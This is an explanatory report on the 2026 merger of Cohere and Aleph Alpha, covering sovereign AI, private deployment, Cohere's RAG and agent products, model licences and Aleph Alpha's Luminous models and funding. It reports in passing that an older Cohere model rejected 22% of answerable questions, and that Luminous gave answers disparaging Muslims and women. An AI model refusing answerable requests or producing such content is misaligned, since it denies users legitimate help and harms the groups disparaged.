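# The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha

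## The deal, the companies and the idea of sovereign AI

On 16 September 2026, two makers of AI language models, Cohere of Toronto and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, signed an agreement to merge. The combined company is to use the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Press reports have valued it at about $20 billion. Both firms sell to businesses and governments rather than to the public, and both describe the deal as a way to offer those customers "sovereign AI", meaning AI whose users keep control over the data, the models, the computers and the law that applies to them. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the deal has closed. Cohere has counted it among its completed transactions since mid-November, but there is little other evidence that it has closed.

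When Cohere announced the signing in September, it said that final regulatory approvals were still outstanding, and Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants*, reported that the deal was expected to close later in the year. On 15 October Cohere still wrote of a "partnership" with Aleph Alpha, in the same sentence as its "acquisition" of Reliant AI. On 13 November it listed Aleph Alpha among four transactions it had "completed" in 2026. This is the best evidence that the deal closed, but it is a single clause in a post about other purchases, and it links to the September signing rather than to a notice of regulatory clearance. Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, using material from the German press agency dpa, wrote on 26 November only that the two firms had agreed to combine. The deal may have closed between mid-October and mid-November,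 or the November post may have been loosely worded.

The companies call the deal a merger, but they are far from equal. Knauth calls it a de facto takeover of Aleph Alpha, and Riehl cites a source familiar with the deal who said in April that Cohere was the buyer. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), published by the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN, puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue (current subscription and contract income, scaled to a year) at $240 million and Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue at less than €1 million. The Aleph Alpha figure is old and the two measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that Cohere is the larger company.

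Cohere was founded in 2019. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company's founders had ties to Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and that its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models. Cohere's main products are the Command language models and a workplace assistant called North.

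Aleph Alpha started the same year, aiming to build a leading German model, but later gave up that goal. According to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026), the company now develops small language models for companies and government agencies, builds tests to check that they work as expected, and helps customers deploy them.

Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland, has several roles in the deal. It was already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, and it leads Cohere's current funding round. Its IT division, Schwarz Digits, runs STACKIT, the cloud service on which the combined company plans to offer its models.

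### Models, weights and where they run

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but people without the weights have to send each question to someone who has them. Much of the argument about sovereignty starts from this dependence.

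A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Cohere's Command models are examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time, so it loses that label as better models appear. Goldman wrote in April 2026 that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had spent billions on staff, chips and data centres. In an October report carried by BÖRSE ONLINE, a German investors' magazine, Gomez stressed that Cohere intends to compete at the forefront of the technology.

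A small language model can run cheaply on modest hardware, and its maker has often specialised it for one field or language. It is usually less broadly capable than a larger model. It can still suit an agency with a narrow task and a few servers of its own, because the agency can keep the model on its own premises if it fits on those servers.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to Goldman, customers can inspect these open-weight models, customise them and run them on their own infrastructure, sometimes without an internet connection. The licence may still limit commercial use. Journalists often call such models "open source", as Deutscher does with Command, but open source in the strict sense also requires a licence without limits on use and enough information about the training for others to build something similar.

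Private deployment means running a model on the customer's own machines or in an isolated cloud, so that the customer's data does not reach the model's maker. It does not require open weights, since a supplier can install a licensed copy of a closed model. According to BÖRSE ONLINE, Cohere's technology can run in private clouds, on the customer's own infrastructure or in fully isolated environments. Cohere also sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send text to a model running elsewhere and get an answer back. No model is therefore sovereign in itself, because the buyer's control depends on where and how the model runs.

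### What sovereign AI means

People use the term "sovereign AI" in two senses, one of which concerns countries. Goldman applies it to "middle powers" such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which want alternatives to American and Chinese technology. They therefore support local model makers and data centres, control over data, and systems that fit national or regional priorities.

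The other sense is about the customer. Cohere's *Sovereign AI in Germany*, a December 2026 guide for German buyers, takes its definition from a study the company commissioned from the market researcher IDC. The guide defines sovereign AI as an organisation's freedom to choose and control how it or others develop, deploy, operate, maintain and govern its AI systems and the technologies underneath them. One in three business leaders in the study struggled to explain the concept in their own words.

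This definition deserves some caution because it comes from a supplier. It is based on the buyer's control, regardless of where the supplier comes from, which is convenient for a Canadian company selling in Germany. It is also more demanding than the everyday definition, in which sovereign AI means keeping data in the home country. The companies use both senses. In Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the joint release of April, Gomez promised customers control over their AI systems and in the same statement appealed to shared Canadian and German values.

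It helps to take the idea apart into the things that a buyer may want to control.

Where the supplier stores the data is the easiest thing to check, and a contract can specify it. But customers can't infer much from the location about who can read the data, because an administrator on another continent may have full access to a server in Frankfurt.

Who runs the computers matters more for a chatbot than for an archive. A customer can encrypt stored files and keep the key, but a model has to process a question in readable form, so the machine's operator can normally see the text. The operator can also interrupt the service or raise its price. STACKIT is meant to address this part of the problem by giving European customers a German operator instead of a large American cloud company.

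If a supplier and a customer fall out, what happens next depends on who holds the model's weights. A supplier that keeps them can alter or retire the model, and the customer has to accept the result, whereas a customer with its own copy can keep running the same version within the terms of the licence. But the customer still has no control over what went into the weights, and its copy will include any bias they contain. Goldman notes that users outside China have worried that Chinese open-weight models favour views of history and politics approved by the Chinese government.

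A supplier's owner can sell it, move its research abroad or drop a product. Ownership can also change after a customer has signed a contract. A German agency that chose Aleph Alpha for being German now has a supplier that a Toronto company is absorbing. Germany plans to take a one-euro stake in Cohere, with special rights, to gain some control over such decisions.

Another concern is which country's courts can compel the supplier. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data that it holds or controls, wherever the servers are. Riehl counts Cohere and the French company Mistral as the only leading AI laboratories based outside the United States and China, and sees this as their appeal. That appeal is limited because a company answers to courts where it does business as well as where it has its headquarters, so a second headquarters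 adds a legal system without removing any. Ilhan Scheer, co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, spoke in the April release of customers who refuse to depend on "a single provider or jurisdiction". A company with two home countries fits that description, but its customers have to consider the courts of both.

### One tax office, three suppliers

Suppose a German tax office wants a chatbot to help its staff draft replies to taxpayers. The staff will paste in letters that contain incomes, addresses and family circumstances. The office could rent a service from an American supplier with servers in Frankfurt, use a Cohere model as a private deployment on STACKIT, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. In this example, the data stays in Germany in all three cases.

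| What the office may want to control | American service, servers in Frankfurt | Cohere model on STACKIT | Open-weight model on the office's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Germany | Germany | Germany |
| Operator of the computers | The supplier or an American cloud company | Schwarz Digits, a German company | The tax office |
| Holder of the weights | The supplier | Depends on the contract | The tax office has a copy |
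| Owner of the supplier | American shareholders | Shareholders of a Canadian-German company, Schwarz Group among them | Whoever owns the model's maker, possibly a Chinese company |
| Courts that can compel the supplier | American and German | Canadian and German at least | Those of the maker's country, but the maker holds no taxpayer data |

The American service passes the test of data location but fails most of the others, so location alone is a weak test. The result for the Cohere model depends on how it is installed. A Canadian court could order Cohere to produce the taxpayers' letters, but if the deployment is properly isolated, Cohere does not have them. Private deployment therefore makes ownership and jurisdiction much less important for the data. German courts could still reach Schwarz Digits as the operator, which is presumably acceptable to a German tax office.

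Isolation depends on how each installation is set up, though. If Cohere's engineers can log in remotely to fix faults, or if the software sends usage records back to Toronto, Cohere again holds something that a court can demand. Private deployment also doesn't protect customers from losing updates to the model. A new owner or a government order could end them, and an office that depends on them would be left with software that still works but gradually becomes outdated.

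The open-weight model gives the office the most control but also the most work, because its own staff have to install the model, secure it, test it for errors and bias, and replace it when something better appears. Many public bodies would pay a supplier to do this, and who that supplier is would then matter again.

None of these arrangements changes who supplies the chips. Goldman cites Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who argued in January 2026 that middle powers can benefit from AI only if they have access to computing power, much of which comes through supply chains that the United States or China controls. Nvidia, the American chip designer, is also an investor in Cohere. The IDC definition covers the technologies an AI system depends on, so hardly any buyer in Germany or Canada could meet a strict reading of it today. In practice, sovereignty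 is therefore a matter of degree, and buyers have to decide which kinds of dependence they can accept.

### Main events, 2019 to December 2026

- 2019: Cohere starts in Toronto and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.
- 2024: Aleph Alpha turns away from frontier models and towards software that helps customers integrate AI into their own systems.
- September 2025: Cohere reaches a valuation of $7 billion.
- 24 April 2026: The two companies announce their plan to combine, and Schwarz Group commits €500 million to Cohere's next funding round.
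- 16 September 2026: The companies sign the combination agreement. Gomez announces it at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal.
- Early October 2026: Aleph Alpha, still under its own name, releases Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, as the news agency dpa-AFX reports in *Aleph Alpha* (2026).
- 15 October 2026: Cohere announces a proposed purchase of AISLE, a company whose systems find and repair software vulnerabilities.
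- 29 October 2026: Cohere announces the first close of its Series E funding round, with a target of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars. Schwarz Group leads and the Canadian government takes part. According to Sacra, a research site for investors, Cohere did not disclose how much money this first close brought in.
- 13 November 2026: Cohere completes the purchase of AISLE and lists Aleph Alpha among its completed transactions.
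- 26 November 2026: Germany's digital ministry confirms that the federal government plans to take a one-euro stake in Cohere and is examining a larger one.

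## Cohere from 2019 to early 2026: models that run on the customer's own machines

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang started Cohere in September 2019. All three had studied computer science at the University of Toronto, and Gomez and Frosst had worked at Google with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton later invested in the company, according to the University of Toronto's *AI startup Cohere raises US$40-million for natural language software*.

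The Logic reported that the founders planned a language-processing platform that other firms could build into their own products. Training a large language model took a supercomputer, which few companies had. Gomez wanted to take the technology out of "these incredibly affluent organizations" and give it to everyone else, according to the University of Toronto's *Startup launched by U of T alumni helps companies' computers talk to customers*. A company with that aim can train a model once and sell access to it many times, mostly to developers at other firms, so it has little need for a consumer app. Gomez still saw plenty of room in the market for Cohere after ChatGPT made chatbots popular with the public.

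This early pitch was about access to the technology. Control over data became a bigger part of it once customers wanted to use language models on confidential documents. Cohere describes an unnamed professional services firm that wanted an assistant able to search tens of millions of documents. The firm planned to use the assistant internally and then sell it to clients, so it needed models that could run inside its own network and its clients' networks. The account comes from Cohere, which was selling to the firm, but banks, hospitals and government agencies commonly have the same problem. Private deployment suits business customers partly because consumers rarely have servers that can run a large model.

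### From an employee's question to an answer with sources

A language model has no information about a company's internal rules unless they were in its training data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies that information by searching the company's documents for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input along with the question.

Cohere gives the example of a customer that connected such a system to its human resources database. If an employee asks how much notice to give before parental leave, the right answer may depend on the employee's work location, job level and union contract.

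Some of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts the manuals and contracts into short chunks, and Cohere's Embed model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a chunk about "maternity and paternity absence" should end up close to a question about parental leave even though they share few words. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

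cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is a chunk's vector. A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 usually means the texts have little to do with each other.

A customer with its own servers needs space on them to store the vectors. According to Cohere, the current version, Embed 5, produces vectors of 256 to 2,048 numbers and can shorten each number to eight bits or a single bit. At four bytes per number, ten million of the longest vectors take up about 82 gigabytes. Ten million of the shortest, at one bit per number, take up about 0.3 gigabytes, but they hold less detail, which makes the search less accurate.

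A Command model turns the employee's question into one or more search queries. In the human resources example, the software first looks up the employee's union and then searches the manuals and contracts. Embed converts the query into a vector, and the search returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to it.

These candidates are only a rough selection, because Embed processed each chunk before anyone had entered the query. Rerank, another Cohere model, compares the text of the query with the text of each candidate and scores the candidate's relevance. This would take too long for millions of chunks but is practical for a few dozen. Cohere illustrates Rerank with the question "What is the capital of the United States?" and five short texts, including one on capital letters and one on capital punishment. All five look related to the question from their wording, but only the text about Washington,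 D.C. answers it.

Command then writes a reply from the best passages and adds citations. Cohere says the model labels individual parts of its answer with the number of the search result that supports them. In an example about sales, the total amount and the number of units sold have separate citations. So the employee can check the notice period against the contract. The answer may still be wrong, because the search may have found an outdated contract or one for a different union.

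Another risk is that the model gives an answer when the documents don't contain one. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on the model of that name, includes a test of this with questions about workplace policies and technical documents. Command A correctly identified 96% of the answerable questions and 91% of the unanswerable ones. An older, more cautious Cohere model caught 95% of the unanswerable questions but also rejected 22% of those it could have answered. Cohere designed this test itself and used language models as judges, so small differences between models mean little.

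The system is private only if all of its parts are. If Command runs on the customer's servers but Embed runs on Cohere's, the customer still sends Cohere the text of every document. A customer that relies on Cohere's servers also has to change models when Cohere retires them. According to Cohere's *Release Notes*, three older Embed models stopped working on 4 April 2026. Vectors from different models are generally not comparable, so a customer that had indexed its documents with one of the retired models had to convert the whole collection again.

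### North and workplace agents

North is Cohere's platform for building and running AI agents at work. An agent is a language model that can use other software over several steps. The model receives descriptions of the available tools, such as a file search or a spreadsheet program. It writes a request for one, North runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. An employee could ask an agent to compare travel costs with the budget and draft a message to the departments that overspent. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026), workers use North to create their own agents, and Cohere sells it alongside Compass, a search engine for internal records.

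Agents need to be more reliable than chatbots because an agent can change a record or send a message before anyone notices a mistake. The Command A report includes results from Taubench, a test in which a model plays a customer service agent with access to a database. Command A completed 60% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance of completing the same task in all four of four attempts was 40%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 13%. The model therefore completed some tasks reliably and failed at others consistently. A company can manage this more easily than random failure if it finds out which tasks the model fails.

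Newer models have improved on this. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that Command A+, which draws on a year of using North with customers, scored 85% on a related telecommunications test set, up from 37% for the previous year's Command A Reasoning. In Cohere's own test of how well an agent in North uses information from earlier sessions, the score rose from 39% to 54%, which is still low for something staff would rely on.

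In October 2026 Cohere released North 2, a new version of the platform. According to Cohere's *North 2*, customers can run it in the cloud, on their own premises or on networks with no outside connection, and administrators can set spending caps and user quotas. The caps are useful because an agent may call a model many times for a single request. North 2 also works with other companies' models, so a customer could replace Cohere's Command model and keep the platform. That would make the customer less dependent on Cohere's models but more dependent on North.

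Cohere also offers Model Vault, a service for customers that want dedicated machines but don't want to run them. Cohere manages the machines, so this is not private deployment in the strict sense. An encrypted version uses confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while the processor is working on it, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read the questions and answers. As of early November 2026, the standard service was available in the United States, Canada and the European Union. The encrypted version ran only in the United States, so European customers, the main audience for the sovereignty argument, could not yet get it in Europe.

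### Fitting a large model onto two processors

Private deployment is only practical if the customer can afford the hardware. Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the main constraint is often memory, which must hold all of the model's weights. When Cohere launched Command A in March 2025, it advertised that the model needed two GPUs while others needed up to 32. In *Introducing Command A*, Willison (2025) took this emphasis as a sign of what Cohere's commercial customers value most.

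Command A has 111 billion parameters, or weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 222 gigabytes, but two of Nvidia's A100 or H100 processors, with 80 gigabytes each, hold only 160. The model fits on two processors only if each weight is stored in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. At eight bits, the weights take up 111 gigabytes, which leaves 49 for everything else.

Much of that remaining space goes to the text in progress. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a standard design, this store grows with the length of the text in every layer of the model. In Command A, three out of four layers use only a window of nearby tokens, so they need no more space once the window is full. Cohere calculates that Command A needs 75% of the space that Meta's smaller Llama 3.3 70B needs with 8,000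 tokens, and only 33% with 128,000. This suits RAG, where the retrieved passages can make the input very long.

The training method also helps to keep the hardware small. After teaching a base model to follow instructions, Cohere trained six specialist versions of it, for code, safety, RAG, mathematics, multilingual work and long texts. It then merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters:

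θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₆θ₆, where the w's add up to 1

Each θᵢ stands for all the parameters of one specialist, and each w sets how much that specialist counts. Cohere chose the w's by trial and error. It then trained six more specialists from the merged model, this time with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It merged those as well. A final round of training improved the model's style and repaired damage from the merging.

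The customer therefore needs memory for only one model instead of six. Merged models scored on average 1.8% below the specialists, with the largest drop in code, and the final round recovered some of this loss. Human raters preferred the model's code answers to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o 30% of the time before that round and 47% of the time after it, counting ties as half.

Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, in this case 25 billion. (These experts are parts of a single model and are unrelated to the six specialists behind Command A.) The design saves computing time but not memory, since any of the parameters may be needed for the next token. Quantisation again reduces the memory needed. At four bits each, the weights take up about 109 gigabytes, so the model fits on two H100s, as Command A does,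 or on one of Nvidia's newer B200s. Cohere describes the loss of quality at four bits as imperceptible.

This is the minimum hardware for running Command A+, and an organisation with thousands of simultaneous users would need more. Cohere measured the model's speed on a machine with eight B200s, so a customer with the minimum hardware should not expect the same speed.

### Licences and the newest Command model

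Anyone can download the weights of the main Command models, but until 2026 the licence ruled out commercial use. Researchers could study Command A and companies could try it out, but a company needed a contract with Cohere to use it in its business. Command A Reasoning had the same terms, and The Decoder reported that commercial users had to contact the sales team.

Cohere released Command A+ on 20 May 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. It was the first Command model under this licence. VentureBeat, citing a post by Gomez, called it a first for the company, but Cohere had already used the licence in March for Transcribe, its speech recognition model. The licence is irrevocable, so a company that has downloaded Command A+ can keep using it even if a later owner of Cohere changes the terms for new models.

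| Model | Release | Parameters | Minimum hardware | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | March 2025 | 111 billion | Two A100s or H100s | Non-commercial |
| Command A Reasoning | August 2025 | 111 billion | One A100 or H100 | Non-commercial |
| Command A+ | May 2026 | 218 billion, 25 billion active | Two H100s or one B200 | Apache 2.0 |
| North Small Translate | Between late August and early November 2026 | 218 billion, 25 billion active | Two H100s or one B200 | Non-commercial |

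As the translation model in the last row shows, Cohere has not moved to open licences for everything.

Command A+ was still the newest Command model in early November 2026. Cohere calls it the last of the Command A family, and two later language models, for coding and translation, are branded North. Cohere may be moving its models to that brand, though it has not announced this. Command A+ scored just under 37 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The Decoder put that roughly level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Gemma is also open-weight and has only 31 billion parameters, so a customer that wants a capable model on modest hardware has alternatives to Cohere.

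### Funding and revenue

Cohere's first two funding rounds raised $170 million, according to the University of Toronto. Its valuation reached $5.5 billion in July 2024, $6.8 billion in August 2025 and $7 billion in September 2025. The last two figures come from the same round, which Cohere extended in September, so the small rise between them is weak evidence of how the business was doing. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push* that the Canadian investors Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital led that round, which raised $600 million, and that Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion in total by April 2026.

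The best-known figure for Cohere's income is $240 million for 2025. Hemmadi describes it as a reported rate of annual recurring revenue, while Deutscher, citing CNBC, calls it revenue. The two can differ widely. For example, a company whose monthly subscription income rises steadily from $10 million in January to $20 million in December ends the year with annual recurring revenue of $240 million, twelve times the December figure, but has taken in only about $180 million. If Cohere's figure is a year-end rate and the company was growing, its revenue for 2025 was probably lower than $240 million.

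The $240 million figure shows that customers were paying for Cohere's products on a substantial scale. At the September 2025 valuation, investors were paying about 29 times annual recurring revenue, which makes sense only if they expected rapid growth. The figure doesn't show whether customers will renew their contracts, how much of the revenue comes from governments, or whether Cohere makes a profit. Profit depends partly on how customers use the models, because Cohere pays for the computing when they send questions to its own service, while the customer pays for it under private deployment. The same revenue could therefore leave Cohere with very different amounts to spend on training its next model.

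## Aleph Alpha from 2019 to 2023: an attempt at a German frontier model

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, and Samuel Weinbach, who came from the consultancy Deloitte, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. Like Cohere's founders, Andrulis wanted to sell language technology to other firms. He also had a political aim, to make Europe independent in AI development, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) reports that the company committed itself to "European values" such as transparency, autonomy and compliance with regulation.

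Aleph Alpha released its first Luminous language models in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. ChatGPT prompted German politicians and investors to look for a domestic equivalent, and Aleph Alpha already had one on the market, with hardly any German competitors. In a written statement for a Bundestag hearing in May 2023, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, Andrulis called Aleph Alpha the only European supplier of foundation models comparable in size to the American ones. He was soon meeting Chancellor Olaf Scholz frequently and appearing in public with the economy minister, Robert Habeck. The Reuters journalists Mukherjee and Ersen wrote in April 2026 that Aleph Alpha was at first seen as Germany's answer to OpenAI.

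The company was much smaller than this reputation suggested, with about 60 employees in late 2023. That autumn the business newspaper Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover and wrote that all of Europe should hope he succeeded. Ludwig Ensthaler, Aleph Alpha's first investor, told Bergen that he wondered whether the cover was a joke. He was impressed by the company's progress but didn't think it had earned that kind of coverage.

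### The Luminous models

Luminous came in three sizes, with 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters. The largest, Luminous-supreme, followed in August 2022. Aleph Alpha trained the models on selected English, German, French, Italian and Spanish texts, using about 400 billion tokens for the smallest model and 588 billion for the largest.

Users could also combine text and images in a prompt, for example by adding a photograph and asking what it showed. Aleph Alpha's researchers had helped to develop the method, called MAGMA. A separate network turns the image into a series of vectors like those the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them as part of the text. Only the connecting parts need training, while the language model's weights stay unchanged, so adding images was much cheaper than training a new model on text and images together.

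In February 2023 Aleph Alpha published a comparison of Luminous-supreme with three models of about 175 billion parameters: OpenAI's original GPT-3, Meta's OPT, and BLOOM, built by an international research project. The comparison covered 16 tasks, including general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. The Decoder reported that Luminous matched GPT-3 on almost all tasks and beat it in one category. The company said in a press release, *Luminous* (2023), that a European model was now level with the world's leading language models and twice as efficient.

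The results support a narrower claim. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had since released the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, less than a month after the press release. Also, most of the tasks were multiple-choice questions. For these, the software calculated the probability the model assigned to each possible answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. A model can do well on such a test without being able to follow instructions or write a usable letter, which people valued in ChatGPT.

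The efficiency claim holds for running the model but not for training it. At 16 bits per parameter, Luminous-supreme needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its weights and GPT-3 needs 350, an important difference for a customer with its own servers. The computing needed for training depends on the amount of text as well as the size of the model. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This gives about 2.5 × 10²³ operations for Luminous-supreme and 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which had 300 billion training tokens. Aleph Alpha had therefore roughly repeated OpenAI's work of 2020 with about a fifth less computing. For a company that had raised €28 million, this was a considerable achievement.

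In *clembench*, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) at the University of Potsdam had nine language models, including Luminous-supreme and newer models, play word and drawing games. In one game, a model had to describe a word without using certain related words, and a second copy of the same model had to guess it. A program checked every move and ended the game if a model kept breaking the rules. Newer models generally played better, and a model on GPT-3's level was by then well behind the leaders. GPT-3's successors differed from it mainly in their ability to follow the rules.

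Luminous also gave answers that contradicted the values Aleph Alpha advertised. Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site, reported that German newspapers tried the model on a public test page and got answers that disparaged Muslims and women, as well as arguments in favour of Hitler. Models trained only to continue text often produce such answers because they imitate their training data. Developers reduce the problem with further training, which European models need too.

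### Tracing an answer to its source

Aleph Alpha's most distinctive research was a method for finding which part of a prompt had led to an answer. The company's researchers and their academic partners presented it in *AtMan* (2023), short for "attention manipulation". The federal research ministry and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse helped fund the work.

A transformer gives each earlier token an attention score whenever it produces a new one, and the score determines how strongly that token affects the result. AtMan first records how probable the model finds its answer. It then turns down the attention scores for one part of the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much less probable the same answer has become:

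influence of a passage = log p(answer) − log p(answer with the passage suppressed)

Suppose a building authority gives a model the local building rules and asks whether a small garage needs a permit. The model answers "no" with a probability of 0.8. If the probability falls to 0.1 when AtMan suppresses the paragraph on garages, that paragraph has an influence of about 2.1. If suppressing the paragraph on fences lowers the probability only to 0.78, the influence is about 0.03. The software can then highlight the paragraph on garages for the official to check.

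The same information often appears more than once in a document, so the model might still have access to it when one sentence is suppressed. AtMan can therefore suppress passages with similar meanings together, using the cosine similarity of their vectors to identify them. It also needs little extra memory because it only runs the model forwards, while many alternatives work backwards from the answer and have to store intermediate results. However, AtMan takes more time because it needs a separate run for each passage it tests.

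Public bodies had good reason to want this, because German administrative law generally requires an authority to state the main reasons for a written decision, and an official can't do that by citing a chatbot. In the statement for the Bundestag, Andrulis argued that users could hardly take responsibility for an important function if they couldn't trace its results or run it on their own infrastructure. Aleph Alpha offered both, so this was a sales argument, but it is sound for decisions about permits or benefits.

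AtMan's highlighting shows that a passage influenced the answer, but the model may have misread that passage. AtMan also covers only the text in the prompt, so if the model answers from its training data, AtMan can't identify the source document. Cohere's model writes its citations itself and may cite a passage that it didn't use. With either method, a person still has to read the source to check the answer.

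### What the $500 million consisted of

On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The Fast Mode's *Aleph Alpha secures over 500m from consortium of established new investors* reports that it had seven new investors, led by Schwarz Group, Bosch Ventures and Ipai, an AI innovation park in Heilbronn. The software company SAP and the American computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise also took part. Habeck and Andrulis presented the news together.

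Less than half of this was investment in the usual sense, in which investors pay for shares. On the day of the announcement, Handelsblatt put the total at €466 million and reported that a large part was a commitment from the Heilbronn park, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwarz, Bosch Invest in AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023). The Financial Times reported that only about a quarter was equity. Many other outlets repeated only the headline figure.

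The German journalist Thomas Knüwer reopened the question in June 2024. A source who had seen the terms told him that the investors had paid about $100 million for about 20% of the shares. The business magazine Capital then obtained Aleph Alpha's unpublished accounts for 2023. Aussiedlerbote's *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background*, an English version of Capital's investigation, reports that less than €110 million had reached the company, which had about €108 million in the bank at the end of the year. In a presentation to investors before the round, Aleph Alpha had sought only $100 million.

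In July 2024 Aleph Alpha gave its own breakdown of the investment package, which added up to €470 million. The German start-up magazine Gründerszene published the breakdown, and The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024) reported it in English.

| Part of the package | Amount | Share of total | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | €110 million | 23% | Aleph Alpha |
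| Research funding | €300 million | 64% | Aleph Alpha Research |
| Order commitments | €60 million | 13% | Aleph Alpha, in return for products and services |

Aleph Alpha could freely spend only the equity. The order commitments were future sales to its own investors, and the company would have to pay to deliver what they bought.

The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the billionaire behind Schwarz Group, provided the research funding as a grant spread over ten years. The grant went to Aleph Alpha Research, a separate company owned by the non-profit Ipai Foundation, and Aleph Alpha had an exclusive licence to sell the results. An earlier Handelsblatt article, cited by Capital, described a looser arrangement in which joint research would be public and other companies could also benefit. In both accounts, Aleph Alpha did not own the organisation that received most of the money.

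Andrulis had told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in early 2024 that the money would arrive in full and that nobody had inflated the figure. This may be true of the package as a whole, since grants and orders also bring in money once they are paid. But readers who saw "raised" and "$500 million" in a funding round announcement would have assumed that investors had bought shares for that amount. Andre Retterath, the chair of the company's board, told Bergen that the unusual structure made a valuation difficult to calculate, and Aleph Alpha never published one.

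The breakdown also helps to explain why Deutscher gave a much smaller figure in September 2026, writing that Aleph Alpha had raised about $126 million in venture funding. The article converts Schwarz Group's €500 million into $573 million, and at that exchange rate €110 million is $126 million. The figure therefore probably covers only the equity from 2023 and leaves out the €28 million from earlier rounds.

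The company's filed accounts support the higher total. Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, its group balance sheet, lists a capital reserve of €138.5 million at the end of 2024. This reserve normally holds what shareholders paid for their shares above face value. The early rounds and the equity from 2023 add up to €138 million, so the reserve cannot include the €300 million research grant.

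### Revenue in 2023

Aleph Alpha had very few sales to support its ambitions. According to Capital, its 2023 accounts showed revenue of less than €1 million and a loss of about €18.9 million. Bergen, who saw documents for investors, also puts revenue at just under €1 million, more than 80% below the €5.9 million the company had forecast.

The €60 million in promised orders was more than 60 times the year's revenue. Apart from its investors' orders, the company had little evidence that customers would pay for Luminous on a large scale. Aussiedlerbote mentions several media reports of users dissatisfied with the model's quality. While its sales were low, Aleph Alpha also had to pay for a much more expensive generation of models.

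### Whether the attempt could have succeeded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Aleph Alpha's bank balance at the end of that year was worth about $116 million at the exchange rate of the November announcement. One such training run would have left little for salaries, failed experiments or the computers needed to serve customers. The research grant came to €30 million a year if paid evenly, so it would have taken more than three years to pay for a run, and by then the leading models would have improved.

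Even if Aleph Alpha had received the whole €470 million in cash at once, it could have afforded perhaps a few attempts at matching GPT-4, and it could not have kept up for long afterwards. In May 2023 Andrulis told the Bundestag that OpenAI already had 20 billion at its disposal and might soon get far more. Aleph Alpha's €470 million was between 2% and 3% of that 20 billion. He also warned that a European alternative to GPT-4 would not be enough, because GPT-5 was already in production, and called for a structure that would secure sovereignty in the long term.

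The company's wish for independence made the gap harder to close. OpenAI and Anthropic received much of their computing power from investors that ran large cloud businesses. Aleph Alpha turned down an offer from the American chipmaker Intel, according to people Bergen interviewed. Andrulis declined to discuss that offer but said he preferred a deal that didn't oblige the company to buy computing resources from its investors. This fit the idea of sovereignty, but it meant paying for computing out of a small budget.

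But money doesn't explain everything. About a week after Aleph Alpha claimed to have caught up with the leaders, Meta presented its LLaMA models. The one with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although training it took about a third of the computing that the formula above gives for Luminous-supreme. Meta had trained a smaller model on more text. LLaMA's training data was mostly English, so it couldn't replace a model in five languages, but it showed that a company could get much more out of a limited budget.

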